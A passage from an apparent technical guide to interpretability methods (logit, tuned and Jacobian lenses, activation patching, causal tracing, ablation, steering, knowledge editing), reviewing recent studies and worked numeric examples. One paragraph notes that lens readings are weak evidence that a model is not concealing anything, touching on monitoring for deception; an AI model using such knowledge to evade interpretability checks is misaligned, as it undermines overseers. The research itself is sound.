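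On some models, the assumptions clearly fail. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their comparison differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

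### Correcting the coordinates

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to fix this. It adds a learned matrix A(ℓ) and a learned vector b(ℓ) for each layer:

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix maps the layer's coordinates to those of the last layer, and the vector approximates what later layers add on average. Training runs ordinary text through the model and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one, so it needs no labels either. The tuned lens allows each layer its own coordinates, but it relies on one mapping per layer working for every prompt.

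The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens on all the language models that Belrose and colleagues tested. But in *LatentLens* (2026), which examines how language models process images, the tuned lens made slightly more image tokens interpretable than the logit lens in one pair of models and fewer in the other three pairs.

Predicting the final output well can also be a drawback. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from b(ℓ), which is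 the same for every prompt. An early prediction from a tuned lens may therefore reflect which tokens are common in general more than what the model has computed about the question.

Gurnee and colleagues prefer a third method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces A(ℓ) with

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

This is the average effect that a small change in the stream at token t has on the last layer's stream at t and later tokens t′. The logit lens is the special case where J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token but the best at revealing intermediate concepts in all six prompt sets. Swapping one concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often. The lens's developers made these comparisons on tasks with known single-token intermediates, which suit it well.

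Even this lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on two sources of error. First, the average Jacobian would be the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's later states if activations followed a normal distribution, but they don't. Second, no linear map can reproduce the nonlinear steps in the remaining layers. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output.

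### Tracing "Paris" through the layers

Suppose a 32-layer model gets the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The table gives invented logit-lens readings for "Paris" in three runs. Each reading shows the token's rank in the vocabulary, followed by its probability.

| Layer | Gradual rise | Late jump | Overtaken by "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,000th, under 0.001 | 9,000th, under 0.001 | 1,500th, under 0.001 |
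| 20 | 25th, 0.01 | 6,000th, under 0.001 | 1st, 0.35 |
| 24 | 4th, 0.08 | 4,000th, under 0.001 | 1st, 0.40 |
| 28 | 2nd, 0.30 | 700th, under 0.001 | 2nd, 0.30 |
| 32 | 1st, 0.85 | 1st, 0.85 | 3rd, 0.04 |

In the first run, many layers each move the stream some way towards "Paris", so it makes sense to test several layers between 12 and 32. In the second, either the last few layers produce the answer or earlier layers hold it in a form the lens can't read, and the curve looks the same either way.

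In the third run, "Paris" leads until something after layer 24 favours "London". The next step is to trace "London" as well and see which attention and MLP outputs raise it. If "the" had overtaken "Paris" instead, the model might have been about to write "the city of Paris", which would still give Paris as the answer.

Probabilities can make a steady process look abrupt. Suppose the log-odds of "Paris" rise by 2 every four layers, from −8 at layer 8 to 4 at layer 32. The probabilities at these layers are 0.0003, 0.002, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Three quarters of the increase falls between layers 20 and 28, although every layer contributed equally to the log-odds. A rank threshold causes a similar distortion, because moving from 11th to 10th puts a token in the top ten, but moving from 5,000th to 11th doesn't.

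### Do correct answers appear only at the end?

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) argues that the late jump is the normal pattern for facts. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model without instruction tuning, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For each question, Gao looked for the first layer at which the logit lens ranked the first token of the correct answer in the top ten. For 702 questions (85.9%), no intermediate layer met this criterion. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and concludes that factual knowledge stays implicit until the final layers make it explicit.

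Gao counts answers that enter the top ten at the last layer together with answers that never enter the top ten, so the result does not show that these answers appeared at the end. The second group could be large, because Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 22% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test and so often favoured a wrong answer. In Gao's control task, Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B could not classify the sentiment of film reviews without examples, yet both scored 100% for late crystallization. Gao excludes them from the comparison for this reason, but the same problem affects any factual question that a model gets wrong.

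The first token also poorly represents many TruthfulQA answers, which are often whole sentences and may begin with "The" or "You". Gao found that answers to questions about logical falsehoods emerged earliest, at layer 22.1 on average, and suggests that models compute such answers instead of recalling them. The number of those answers that begin with "Yes" or "No" may be just as relevant.

The size of the effect varies widely between models: 93.4% for Pythia-6.9B, about 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, 37.3% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and about 27% for Mistral-7B. For the original Qwen model, the figure fell to 64.7% when the threshold was the top 100 tokens instead of the top ten, and rose to 100% when it was only the top token.

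Gao repeated the test with a tuned lens in case the logit lens can't read the earlier layers. The rate was almost the same, 85.7%, but both rates include many answers the model may never have favoured. The two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of the questions. For answers that did appear earlier, the reported averages imply that the logit lens first showed them around layer 23 and the tuned lens around layer 8. Such an early appearance is consistent with the tendency of tuned lenses to favour common tokens.

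Older results on a different model suggest the opposite. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models’ Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used the logit lens on Llama-2-7B-chat with prompts that ask for a specific entity, such as a capital city. When the model answered correctly, the first token of the answer ranked first in about 78% of cases and in the top five in 93%, at the best layer before the output and averaged over types of fact. These results don't refute Gao's numbers for Qwen, because Llama-2-7B-chat is instruction-tuned and the researchers selected cases it got right. They do suggest that much of the effect depends on the model and on which answers the researcher counts.

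### Why a probe can succeed where the lens shows nothing

The logit lens can miss an answer that a layer already encodes. Suppose a toy model's residual stream has two dimensions, and the output layer uses the first dimension as the logit for "Paris" and its negative as the logit for "Rome". At layer 15, the stream is (0, 3) when the answer is Paris and (0, −3) when it is Rome. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives each city a probability of 0.5 on every question, while a linear probe that reads the second dimension is always right. If layer 30 copies the second dimension into the first, the lens will show the correct answer from that layer on, even though layer 30 only moved the information and did not retrieve it.

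A tuned lens could learn to swap the two dimensions if the swap also helped on ordinary text. It would fail if layer 15 stored cities and people in ways that required conflicting translations.

A probe's task is also easier. To enter the top ten, "Paris" has to outrank nearly the whole vocabulary, including words that are likely in any sentence. If it ranks around 400th on questions about Paris and around 4,000th on others, a probe can separate the two groups from this logit alone. The information may also be at a different token. If attention moves it from "Eiffel Tower" to the end of the prompt only at layer 25, a lens on the last token won't show it before then, while a probe on "Tower" may detect it at a much earlier layer.

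To test whether an answer forms late, a researcher could keep only questions that the model answers correctly with a single token, then train a probe to identify the answer at layers where the lens doesn't yet show it. If the probe succeeds on held-out entities and templates, the activations contain information about the answer before the lens can show it. If the probe fails, it is more likely that the answer forms late, although a probe can also fail because it had too little training data.

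### Curves as a sign of hallucination

If right and wrong answers produce different curves, the curves might reveal a hallucination, a false or unsupported answer that the model presents as fact. Jiang and colleagues tested this on facts that Llama-2-7B-chat could demonstrably recall. They wrote several prompts for each fact and kept the facts for which the model answered one prompt correctly and another incorrectly.

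In most of the failures, the correct token never became prominent. In others, it rose around layer 20, as it did in successful runs, but the wrong answer later overtook it, much as happens to "Paris" in the third run above. MLP outputs near the end of the network contributed most to this reversal.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect hallucinations from the probability curve of the token the model actually produced, so the classifier doesn't need to be given the right answer. Its accuracy was 83.9% with logit-lens curves, 85.4% with tuned-lens curves and 87.9% with both (the paper's headline figure of 88%). With both, accuracy was 87.8% on the 13-billion-parameter version and 82.2% on Pythia-6.9B.

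These results are good for such a simple method, but they probably overstate how well it detects false answers. Jiang and colleagues split the curves at random, so the same prompt templates, and possibly the same facts, could appear in both training and test data. Also, in a sample of about 200 wrong answers, nearly half were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text instead of wrong entities. For example, when asked for Isaac Barrow's professional field, the model replied that it was "not clear" from the information provided. A classifier could detect many such cases by distinguishing the curve of a common word like "not" from that of a name or a profession.

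This could also explain why Jiang and colleagues found that hallucinated tokens are visible to the tuned lens from the earliest layers. A tuned lens would show "not" early on many prompts because the word is common. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest that the model speculates before it has processed the question.

Later detectors use more of the lens's output. *TriLens* (2026) calculates the entropy of the whole distribution at each layer, separately for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible, so it doesn't depend on which word the model produced. But it can also be high for harmless reasons, such as when a question has many good answers.

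*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) looks for reversals instead. It subtracts each layer's probabilities from the next layer's and takes the cosine similarity between successive changes. Suppose the probabilities of "Paris", "London" and all other words go from (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and then to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The changes are (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (−0.4, 0.4, 0), and their cosine is −0.5. The method treats a sufficiently negative cosine as a sign of hallucination. But the cosine would be the same if "London" had led first and "Paris" had overtaken it, so a reversal can also be a correction. Any such signal needs testing on new facts and new templates, since rewording a question may itself shift the late layers.

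### Choosing when to use a lens

A lens works well as a first screen when there are no labels and the answer is a single token that the researcher can name in advance. It needs only one run per prompt to show which layers to examine more closely. It makes sense to try it first on questions the model answers correctly, because a lens that shows nothing there can't reveal much about the questions the model gets wrong.

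It also helps to compare the target word with an unrelated one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for facts that a model represents but doesn't output after conforming to a majority of other models. It measures how often the relevant name reaches the top 100 within a band of layers fixed in advance, then subtracts the rate for an unrelated name. Without this subtraction, a name could seem to be present because the lens ranks it highly on every prompt.

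Names that span several tokens are harder to read. *Silent Dissent* looks for the first token of each main word in a name and drops any token that two candidate names share. This works for distinctive names but leaves fragments that are easy to misread. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a transcript involving blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext". Reading whole phrases requires other methods, such as Patchscopes, which has a model describe an activation in words.

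Abstract properties are even harder to read, because a model can use a property without representing its name. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage set in the past and asked for the next word. The model continued in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the top tokens of the Jacobian lens. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear over the same passage. The absence of "secret" or "lie" from a lens's top tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't concealing anything, and these words may appear only because the conversation is about secrets or lies.

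## Testing candidate layers by intervention

A probe or a lens can show that an activation contains the name "Paris", but not whether the model would have answered differently without it. Researchers test this by changing the activation and letting the rest of the model run as usual.

### Patching an activation

Activation patching needs two prompts that call for different answers. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher then

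1. runs the clean prompt and stores its activations,
2. runs the corrupted prompt and records the output,
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation at one site with the stored clean one, and
4. measures how far the replacement moves the output towards the clean answer.

A common output measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Writing m for this measure, the normalised effect of a patch is

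effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching. The effect is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, applied this procedure to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the two names. Patching the output of a single attention head in layer 9 gave an effect of 1.02, while a head in layer 10 had a strongly negative effect. The effects of different components therefore need not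 add up to 1. Some components push towards the wrong name, so patching a helpful one alone can give an effect above 1, and two sites that carry the same information one after the other can each have an effect near 1.

The size of an effect also depends on the output measure. As with the logit-lens curves, the same change in logits shifts a probability that starts near 0.5 more than one that starts near 0 or 1. The logit difference avoids this problem, and it is unaffected by changes that raise both cities' logits equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, favour it for finding where in a model something happens. The logit difference can't show when a third answer overtakes both cities, so it helps to check the top answer as well.

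### Restoring and removing

Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Removing it from a clean run tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can give different results.

In a toy model, layers 10 and 14 each look up the city independently. In the redundant version, the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them supplies "Paris", and −1 if neither does. In the joint version, it is 3 only if both do.

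| Intervention | Redundant version | Joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Restore layer 10 in the corrupted run | rises to 3 | stays at −1 |
| Remove layer 10 from the clean run | stays at 3 | falls to −1 |
| Restore both layers | rises to 3 | rises to 3 |
| Remove both layers | falls to −1 | falls to −1 |

A researcher who removed only one layer at a time from the redundant version would wrongly conclude that neither layer matters, as would one who restored only one layer at a time in the joint version. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that this either-or redundancy hides components from searches that corrupt a clean run.

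Whether an activation is sufficient also depends on what the two prompts share. The corrupted prompt still contains "is in the city of", so an activation that restores "Paris" may carry only the landmark's identity, while the rest of the prompt indicates that the answer should be a city.

Munigety found components that contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Some sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small responded mainly to one particular name, and removing one of them lowered that name's logit by about 0.7. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts. But each feature mattered mostly for its own name, so removing all fifteen may have reduced the margin on any one prompt by only about 0.7. The average logit difference was 3.73, so a reduction of that size would rarely change the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that accuracy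 is a coarse measure for this test than that the features are redundant.

### Choosing the corruption

The corruption determines which information a patch can locate. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the city, the country and the age of the building, but not the question. Patching after replacing "city" with "country" would instead trace how the model works out what the prompt asks for. Zhang and Nanda therefore expect corrupting different tokens to point to different places in the model.

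Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name. This doesn't require a second landmark, so it is easy to apply to thousands of facts. Zhang and Nanda worry that because a model never sees such noise in training, results based on its reaction may be unreliable or even illusory. Swapping in another landmark's name keeps the corrupted prompt close to ordinary text.

Swapping words requires the positions in the two prompts to correspond, so in the Eiffel Tower example, the second landmark needs as many tokens as the first. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, could patch only replaced and misspelled words, because dropping words or inserting distracting ones changed the number of tokens. It also excluded any remaining pair of prompts whose token counts differed.

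### Causal tracing and windows of layers

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the form of patching that uses noise, in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated the procedure on newer models. They compared two ordinary left-to-right models (LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) with two masked diffusion models (LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B), which generate text by filling in masked tokens.

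Park and Jo used only facts that the model already answered correctly with a single token. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject (the landmark, in the example above), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored clean activations at one token and layer at a time and calculated the normalised effect from the probability of the correct answer.

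In all four models, the effect was strongest at the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, where it came mainly from the MLPs, and at the answer position in the upper layers, where it came mainly from attention. The upper site is unsurprising because the output layer works on that position. At the early site, the peak effect was 65% to 86% in LLaMA, depending on how confident the model was, and 17% to 31% in LLaDA. The difference persisted when Park and Jo compared facts on which the two models were equally confident, so recall in LLaDA is probably spread over more sites.

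The normalised effect becomes unstable when the corruption barely changes the output. If the probability of the right answer is 0.06 on the clean prompt and 0.05 on the corrupted one, a shift of 0.01 counts as full recovery. In the comparison at equal confidence, Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1.

A single layer's MLP adds so little to the residual stream that restoring its output alone has almost no visible effect. Park and Jo therefore restored the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. This makes the effect visible but harder to locate. If only layer 8 mattered, every ten-layer window that included it would show an effect, and the profile would have a plateau about ten layers wide.

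Restoring a window of several layers together can also exaggerate effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest this may be because it blocks corrupted information from flowing between those layers, which restoring one layer can't do. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. Restoring the whole residual stream at a token needs no window, but a large effect at layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 produced the relevant information, because the stream also carries what earlier layers added.

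### Ablation and compensation

Ablation removes a component's contribution from an otherwise ordinary run. The researcher can replace the contribution with zeros, with its average over a dataset or with its value on an unrelated prompt. Suppose one dimension of an activation varies between 9 and 11, and the model uses this variation to track whether a statement is true. Replacing the value with the average, 10, removes this information and little else. Replacing it with zero also removes the constant 10 that later layers may rely on, so the model's answer could change for reasons unrelated to truth. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists several studies in which the choice of ablation changed which components seemed to matter.

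Park and Jo also set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in each ten-layer window and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They compared the resulting ranking of windows with the one from causal tracing, which restores activations instead of removing them. The rank correlation was 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the two methods put the windows in nearly the same order in these models.

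Ablating a layer can understate its importance because later layers may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one layer of a 32-layer language model was ablated, later layers made up for part of the loss. The compensation was clearest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed. Some later attention layers contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally suppress the leading token suppressed it less. If a layer normally adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", and later layers add 1.5 more than usual when it is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.5.

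Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute part of the compensation to the normalisation before the output layer. Suppose the stream has a component of length 3 that favours "Paris" and a perpendicular component of length 4 that weakly favours it too, giving a total length of 5. Removing the first component leaves a vector of length 4, which normalisation stretches back to the usual size, making the second component 25% larger. The second component then contributes more to the prediction of "Paris", although no part of the model has detected the removal. Rushing and Nanda also found that a few neurons often accounted for most of the compensation in an MLP layer, while many others made small changes that largely cancelled out.

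Compensation makes a null result from a single ablation hard to interpret. One remedy is to hold the later layers at their values from the clean run, which shows the ablated layer's direct contribution. Another, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes to Gong and colleagues, is to ablate the main components first and then look for others whose removal now has a larger effect.

### Estimating many patches from one gradient

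Patching every site in a transcript can take tens of thousands of runs. A gradient gives an estimate for all the sites at once:

effect on m ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂m/∂h

where the gradient ∂m/∂h comes from the corrupted run. It measures how quickly the output changes with a small change in the activation, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole distance to the clean activation. The method needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass.

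Park and Jo used a similar estimate, multiplying each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log probability to approximate the effect of setting that output to zero. The estimate's rank correlation with causal tracing was 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. In the redundant toy model, slightly weakening layer 10 changes nothing as long as layer 14 still supplies "Paris". The gradient in the clean run is therefore zero for both layers, although removing both would change the answer. A gradient is best used to shortlist sites for actual patching. Patching some low-ranked sites as well can reveal any that the gradient missed.

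### Steering along a probe's direction, and erasing it

Patching replaces everything in an activation, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the particular direction that a probe found. Steering tests this more directly by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation, h ← h + αŵ, where ŵ has length 1, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the activation at all. Xun's near-perfect probes on Pythia mostly failed this comparison.

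A probe's weights are often a poor steering direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of its logistic probes with the direction along which the two classes differ. The typical cosine between them was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Because some of a logistic probe's weights only cancel noise, steering along them also pushes the activation in directions mostly unrelated to the label. The difference of the class means avoids this problem, and in that study it was also more stable when the training questions changed. If steering along logistic weights fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

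Erasure tests whether the model needs the direction. It removes the activation's component along the direction:

h ← h − (ŵ · h)ŵ

Erasing a probe's weight direction can leave most of the difference between the class means intact. If the cosine between the weight vector and that difference is 0.30, erasure leaves √(1 − 0.30²), or about 95%, of the distance between the means. The original probe can no longer separate the classes, but a new probe might do so easily, and so might later layers.

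After erasing a property from a model's activations, researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe can still recover the property, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model needs it. If the probe fails and the answer still doesn't change, the model didn't need that information in a linearly readable form at that site, although it may have used a copy at another token. If the answer does change, researchers can remove random directions instead to test whether general damage to the activations could explain the change.

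### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Causal tracing became widely known through knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a model's weights without retraining it. ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a store of associations. The MLP's inner activation at the last token of the subject serves as a key k, and Wk is the value that the MLP adds to the stream. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME uses optimisation to find a value v* that produces "Rome", then changes the weights to

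W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes which keys usually occur in text and keeps the change small for other subjects. Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, so the key for the Eiffel Tower now yields the new value. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, assuming that the best place to change a fact is where the model recalls it.

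*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layer where an edit works best is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on other models found the same, and it chooses layers using gradients instead of causal tracing.

Other work still relies on tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J-6B. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4, and specific instances in layers 13 to 15, so the method edits each at its own layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers in a multimodal version of Gemma 3. Edits to the traced layers were slightly more reliable (95.2% against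 94.8%) and scored about four points higher on a finer-grained test of generalisation, but about two points lower on the matching test of whether other knowledge stayed intact. Tracing therefore had at most a modest advantage.

Park and Jo tested whether causal tracing predicts where edits succeed. They moved a four-layer editing window through each diffusion model and ranked the windows by how often the edit succeeded. The correlation between this ranking and the one from causal tracing was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. The localisation methods agreed with one another on Dream, so a faulty tracing result is unlikely to explain the low correlation. Tracing scores fell after the early to middle layers, but edits continued to work over a much broader range, including many layers that contributed little to recall.

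The 0.98 is weaker support for tracing than it looks. It compares averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that the best layer for editing a particular fact is the layer where tracing peaks for that fact. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than windows. Park and Jo chose where to edit by measuring editing success on separate facts rather than relying on tracing, and picked layers 4 to 7 for both diffusion models.

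Causal tracing may also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is worded differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 XL. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle in Seattle, two wordings gave layer 14 and another gave layer 18.

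These are only a few examples, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs deeper investigation. The wordings also differ somewhat in meaning, since being a city's most iconic structure involves more than being located there. The results still fell in a similar region of the model, so they are stronger evidence against using tracing to identify a single layer than against using it to find a broad region.

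The main reply to the editing results is that the layer where a model recalls a fact need not be the layer where an edit works best. Tracing is meant to find activations that carry the original fact to the answer. An edit only has to insert a strong enough signal for the new answer at a point where the model has already identified the subject. The formula for W′ would produce v* at any layer, even one that never supplied the original fact.

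An edit by Benz and colleagues fits this reply. They used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL. In the original model, tokens related to South Africa first entered the logit lens's top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. Tracing had pointed to layer 7, and an edit there gave similar results. The edit seems to have overridden the usual route to the answer instead of changing what that route retrieves.

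The reply is a convincing defence of tracing for studying recall. It also means that successfully editing a fact at a layer is poor evidence that the model stores the fact there. Tracing needs support from other tests of recall, such as ablation and patching with different corruptions.

Friedman and Song (*Circuit-Diff*, 2026) reverse the usual order by editing a fact first and then looking for what changed. They edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris and compared the model's features before and after. Counting changed features was not informative, because the comparison picked up even tiny changes. Across 500 edits, about 94% of the features in the edited model's graph for the new answer counted as newly active. Requiring each feature to change more than features did on unrelated prompts reduced this to 14%.

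Friedman and Song then changed the activations of the selected features in the unedited model. Changing the top 5% of inject features raised the logit of the new answer by about 10 points. Changing an equally large set, chosen by its influence on the answer without using an edit, raised it by about 6. The edit-based selection was no better than this baseline at suppressing the old answer, and after filtering it was worse. In the Paris example, the features that disappeared were mostly at the last token in layers 15 to 25. This is far from the subject-token site that tracing usually finds, so the method probably picks up consequences of recall as well as recall itself.

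### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction, or a subspace of a few directions, to isolate a single property. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

The paper's toy network has three hidden units, which take the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x for an input x. With weights that reproduce the effect it describes, the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

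Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for input 5, but the patch produces it by activating h₂, which no ordinary input does.

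Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, a comparison that exposes the problem in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues found a similar result in the task of choosing between two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in their study, patching one direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP scored −8% on the same scale.

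If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, that is a warning sign that the direction isn't genuine, but not proof. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. This can happen when other parts of the activation counteract the direction's effect. Checking that the patched activation has a normal size doesn't help either, because patching one direction never moves the activation further than replacing all of it would, and in the toy network it moves the activation half as far.

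Makelov and colleagues propose more specific checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patch along what remains. In the toy network, this leaves only h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the effect vanishes. An effect that stayed about the same would have been evidence against the illusion. Another is to compare how much the connected and disconnected parts vary over ordinary inputs. A connected part that hardly varies is probably dormant.

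Wu and colleagues reply that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Their reply is reasonable when the aim is to control a model, because a direction that reliably changes the answer is useful however it does so. It is less persuasive when the aim is to find which layer encodes a fact. In the toy network, patching along the chosen direction succeeds even though h₂ is not part of the ordinary computation.

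### Training probes on the results of patching

Researchers usually train a probe to predict a label such as "true statement", then test whether the model uses what the probe found. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* combines these steps by using the outcome of a patch as the label. It had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve a question step by step, then patched the activation at each token of this reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. It labelled the activation 1 if the patched run gave the right answer and 0 otherwise.

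Across 25 reasoning tasks, 17% of the activations from Llama and 28% of those from Qwen recovered the answer. On new questions, linear probes predicted whether an activation would recover the answer, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The control labels described in an earlier section showed that the probes detected more than an activation's position in the reasoning.

Unlike an ordinary truth label, this label reflects the effect of an activation. But the probe can detect a property that accompanies successful patches without causing them. Chance also affects the labels. On yes-or-no tasks, 46% of the patches into Qwen succeeded, and many of these may have been lucky guesses. The probe's AUROC was only 0.64 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.52 on a task about judging causes.

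These probes also reveal little about where in the network the useful information appears, because the study patched only three late layers in each model and the mean AUROC varied by at most 0.02 between them. Labelling still required a patched run for each of about 1.8 million activations per layer in Llama and 2.2 million in Qwen. A trained probe could reduce the number of patched runs in later searches by selecting promising activations. It would work best on the kind of task it was trained on, because the mean AUROC fell to 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen on other tasks.

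The researchers also used the labels for steering. For each question, they averaged the activations that had recovered the answer and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then rotated the last activation of the immediate-answer prompt to point in the direction of the resulting vector. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% when the models reasoned step by step.

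This doesn't mean that the models could have reached such accuracy unaided, because sorting the activations requires the correct answer to each question, and the direction may partly encode that answer. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task removed the benefit, and an attempt to predict a question's direction from its prompt alone also failed. However, on multi-step arithmetic problems, the steered models wrote out short calculations before answering, so the rotation did more than insert a final answer.

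## Finding where factual knowledge and truth can be read

A researcher who wants to find the layers where a model encodes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has to decide what a probe should predict before training it. Studies of knowledge and truth use three different labels, and a layer that works well for predicting one may not work well for the others.

### Three labels for one fact

| Label | A positive case | Data it requires |
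|---|---|---|
| Statement truth: the input is true | The model reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | Statements whose truth the researcher has checked; the same labels work for every model |
| Answer correctness: the model's own answer is right | The model answers "Canberra" | Answers from the model under study and a reference answer for each question; every model needs new labels |
| Knowledge: the model has the fact | The model scores "Canberra" above "Sydney", "Melbourne" and other cities, whatever it answers | Many candidate answers to each question, with a score from the model for each |

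These labels can disagree. A model may have the fact and still answer "Sydney", or guess the right city without having encountered the fact. Statement truth is the easiest label to collect, but it gives the least information about a particular model, because a statement has the same label even if the model has never encountered Canberra.

### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge through pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. A model's knowledge of a fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

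K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

Here q is the question, a is a correct answer, ã is an incorrect one, and S is any score that uses information from the model. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the study used only one wording per question to save computation.

Take the question "Who wrote Middlemarch?", with two correct answers (George Eliot and her real name, Mary Ann Evans) and three incorrect ones. The scores are invented:

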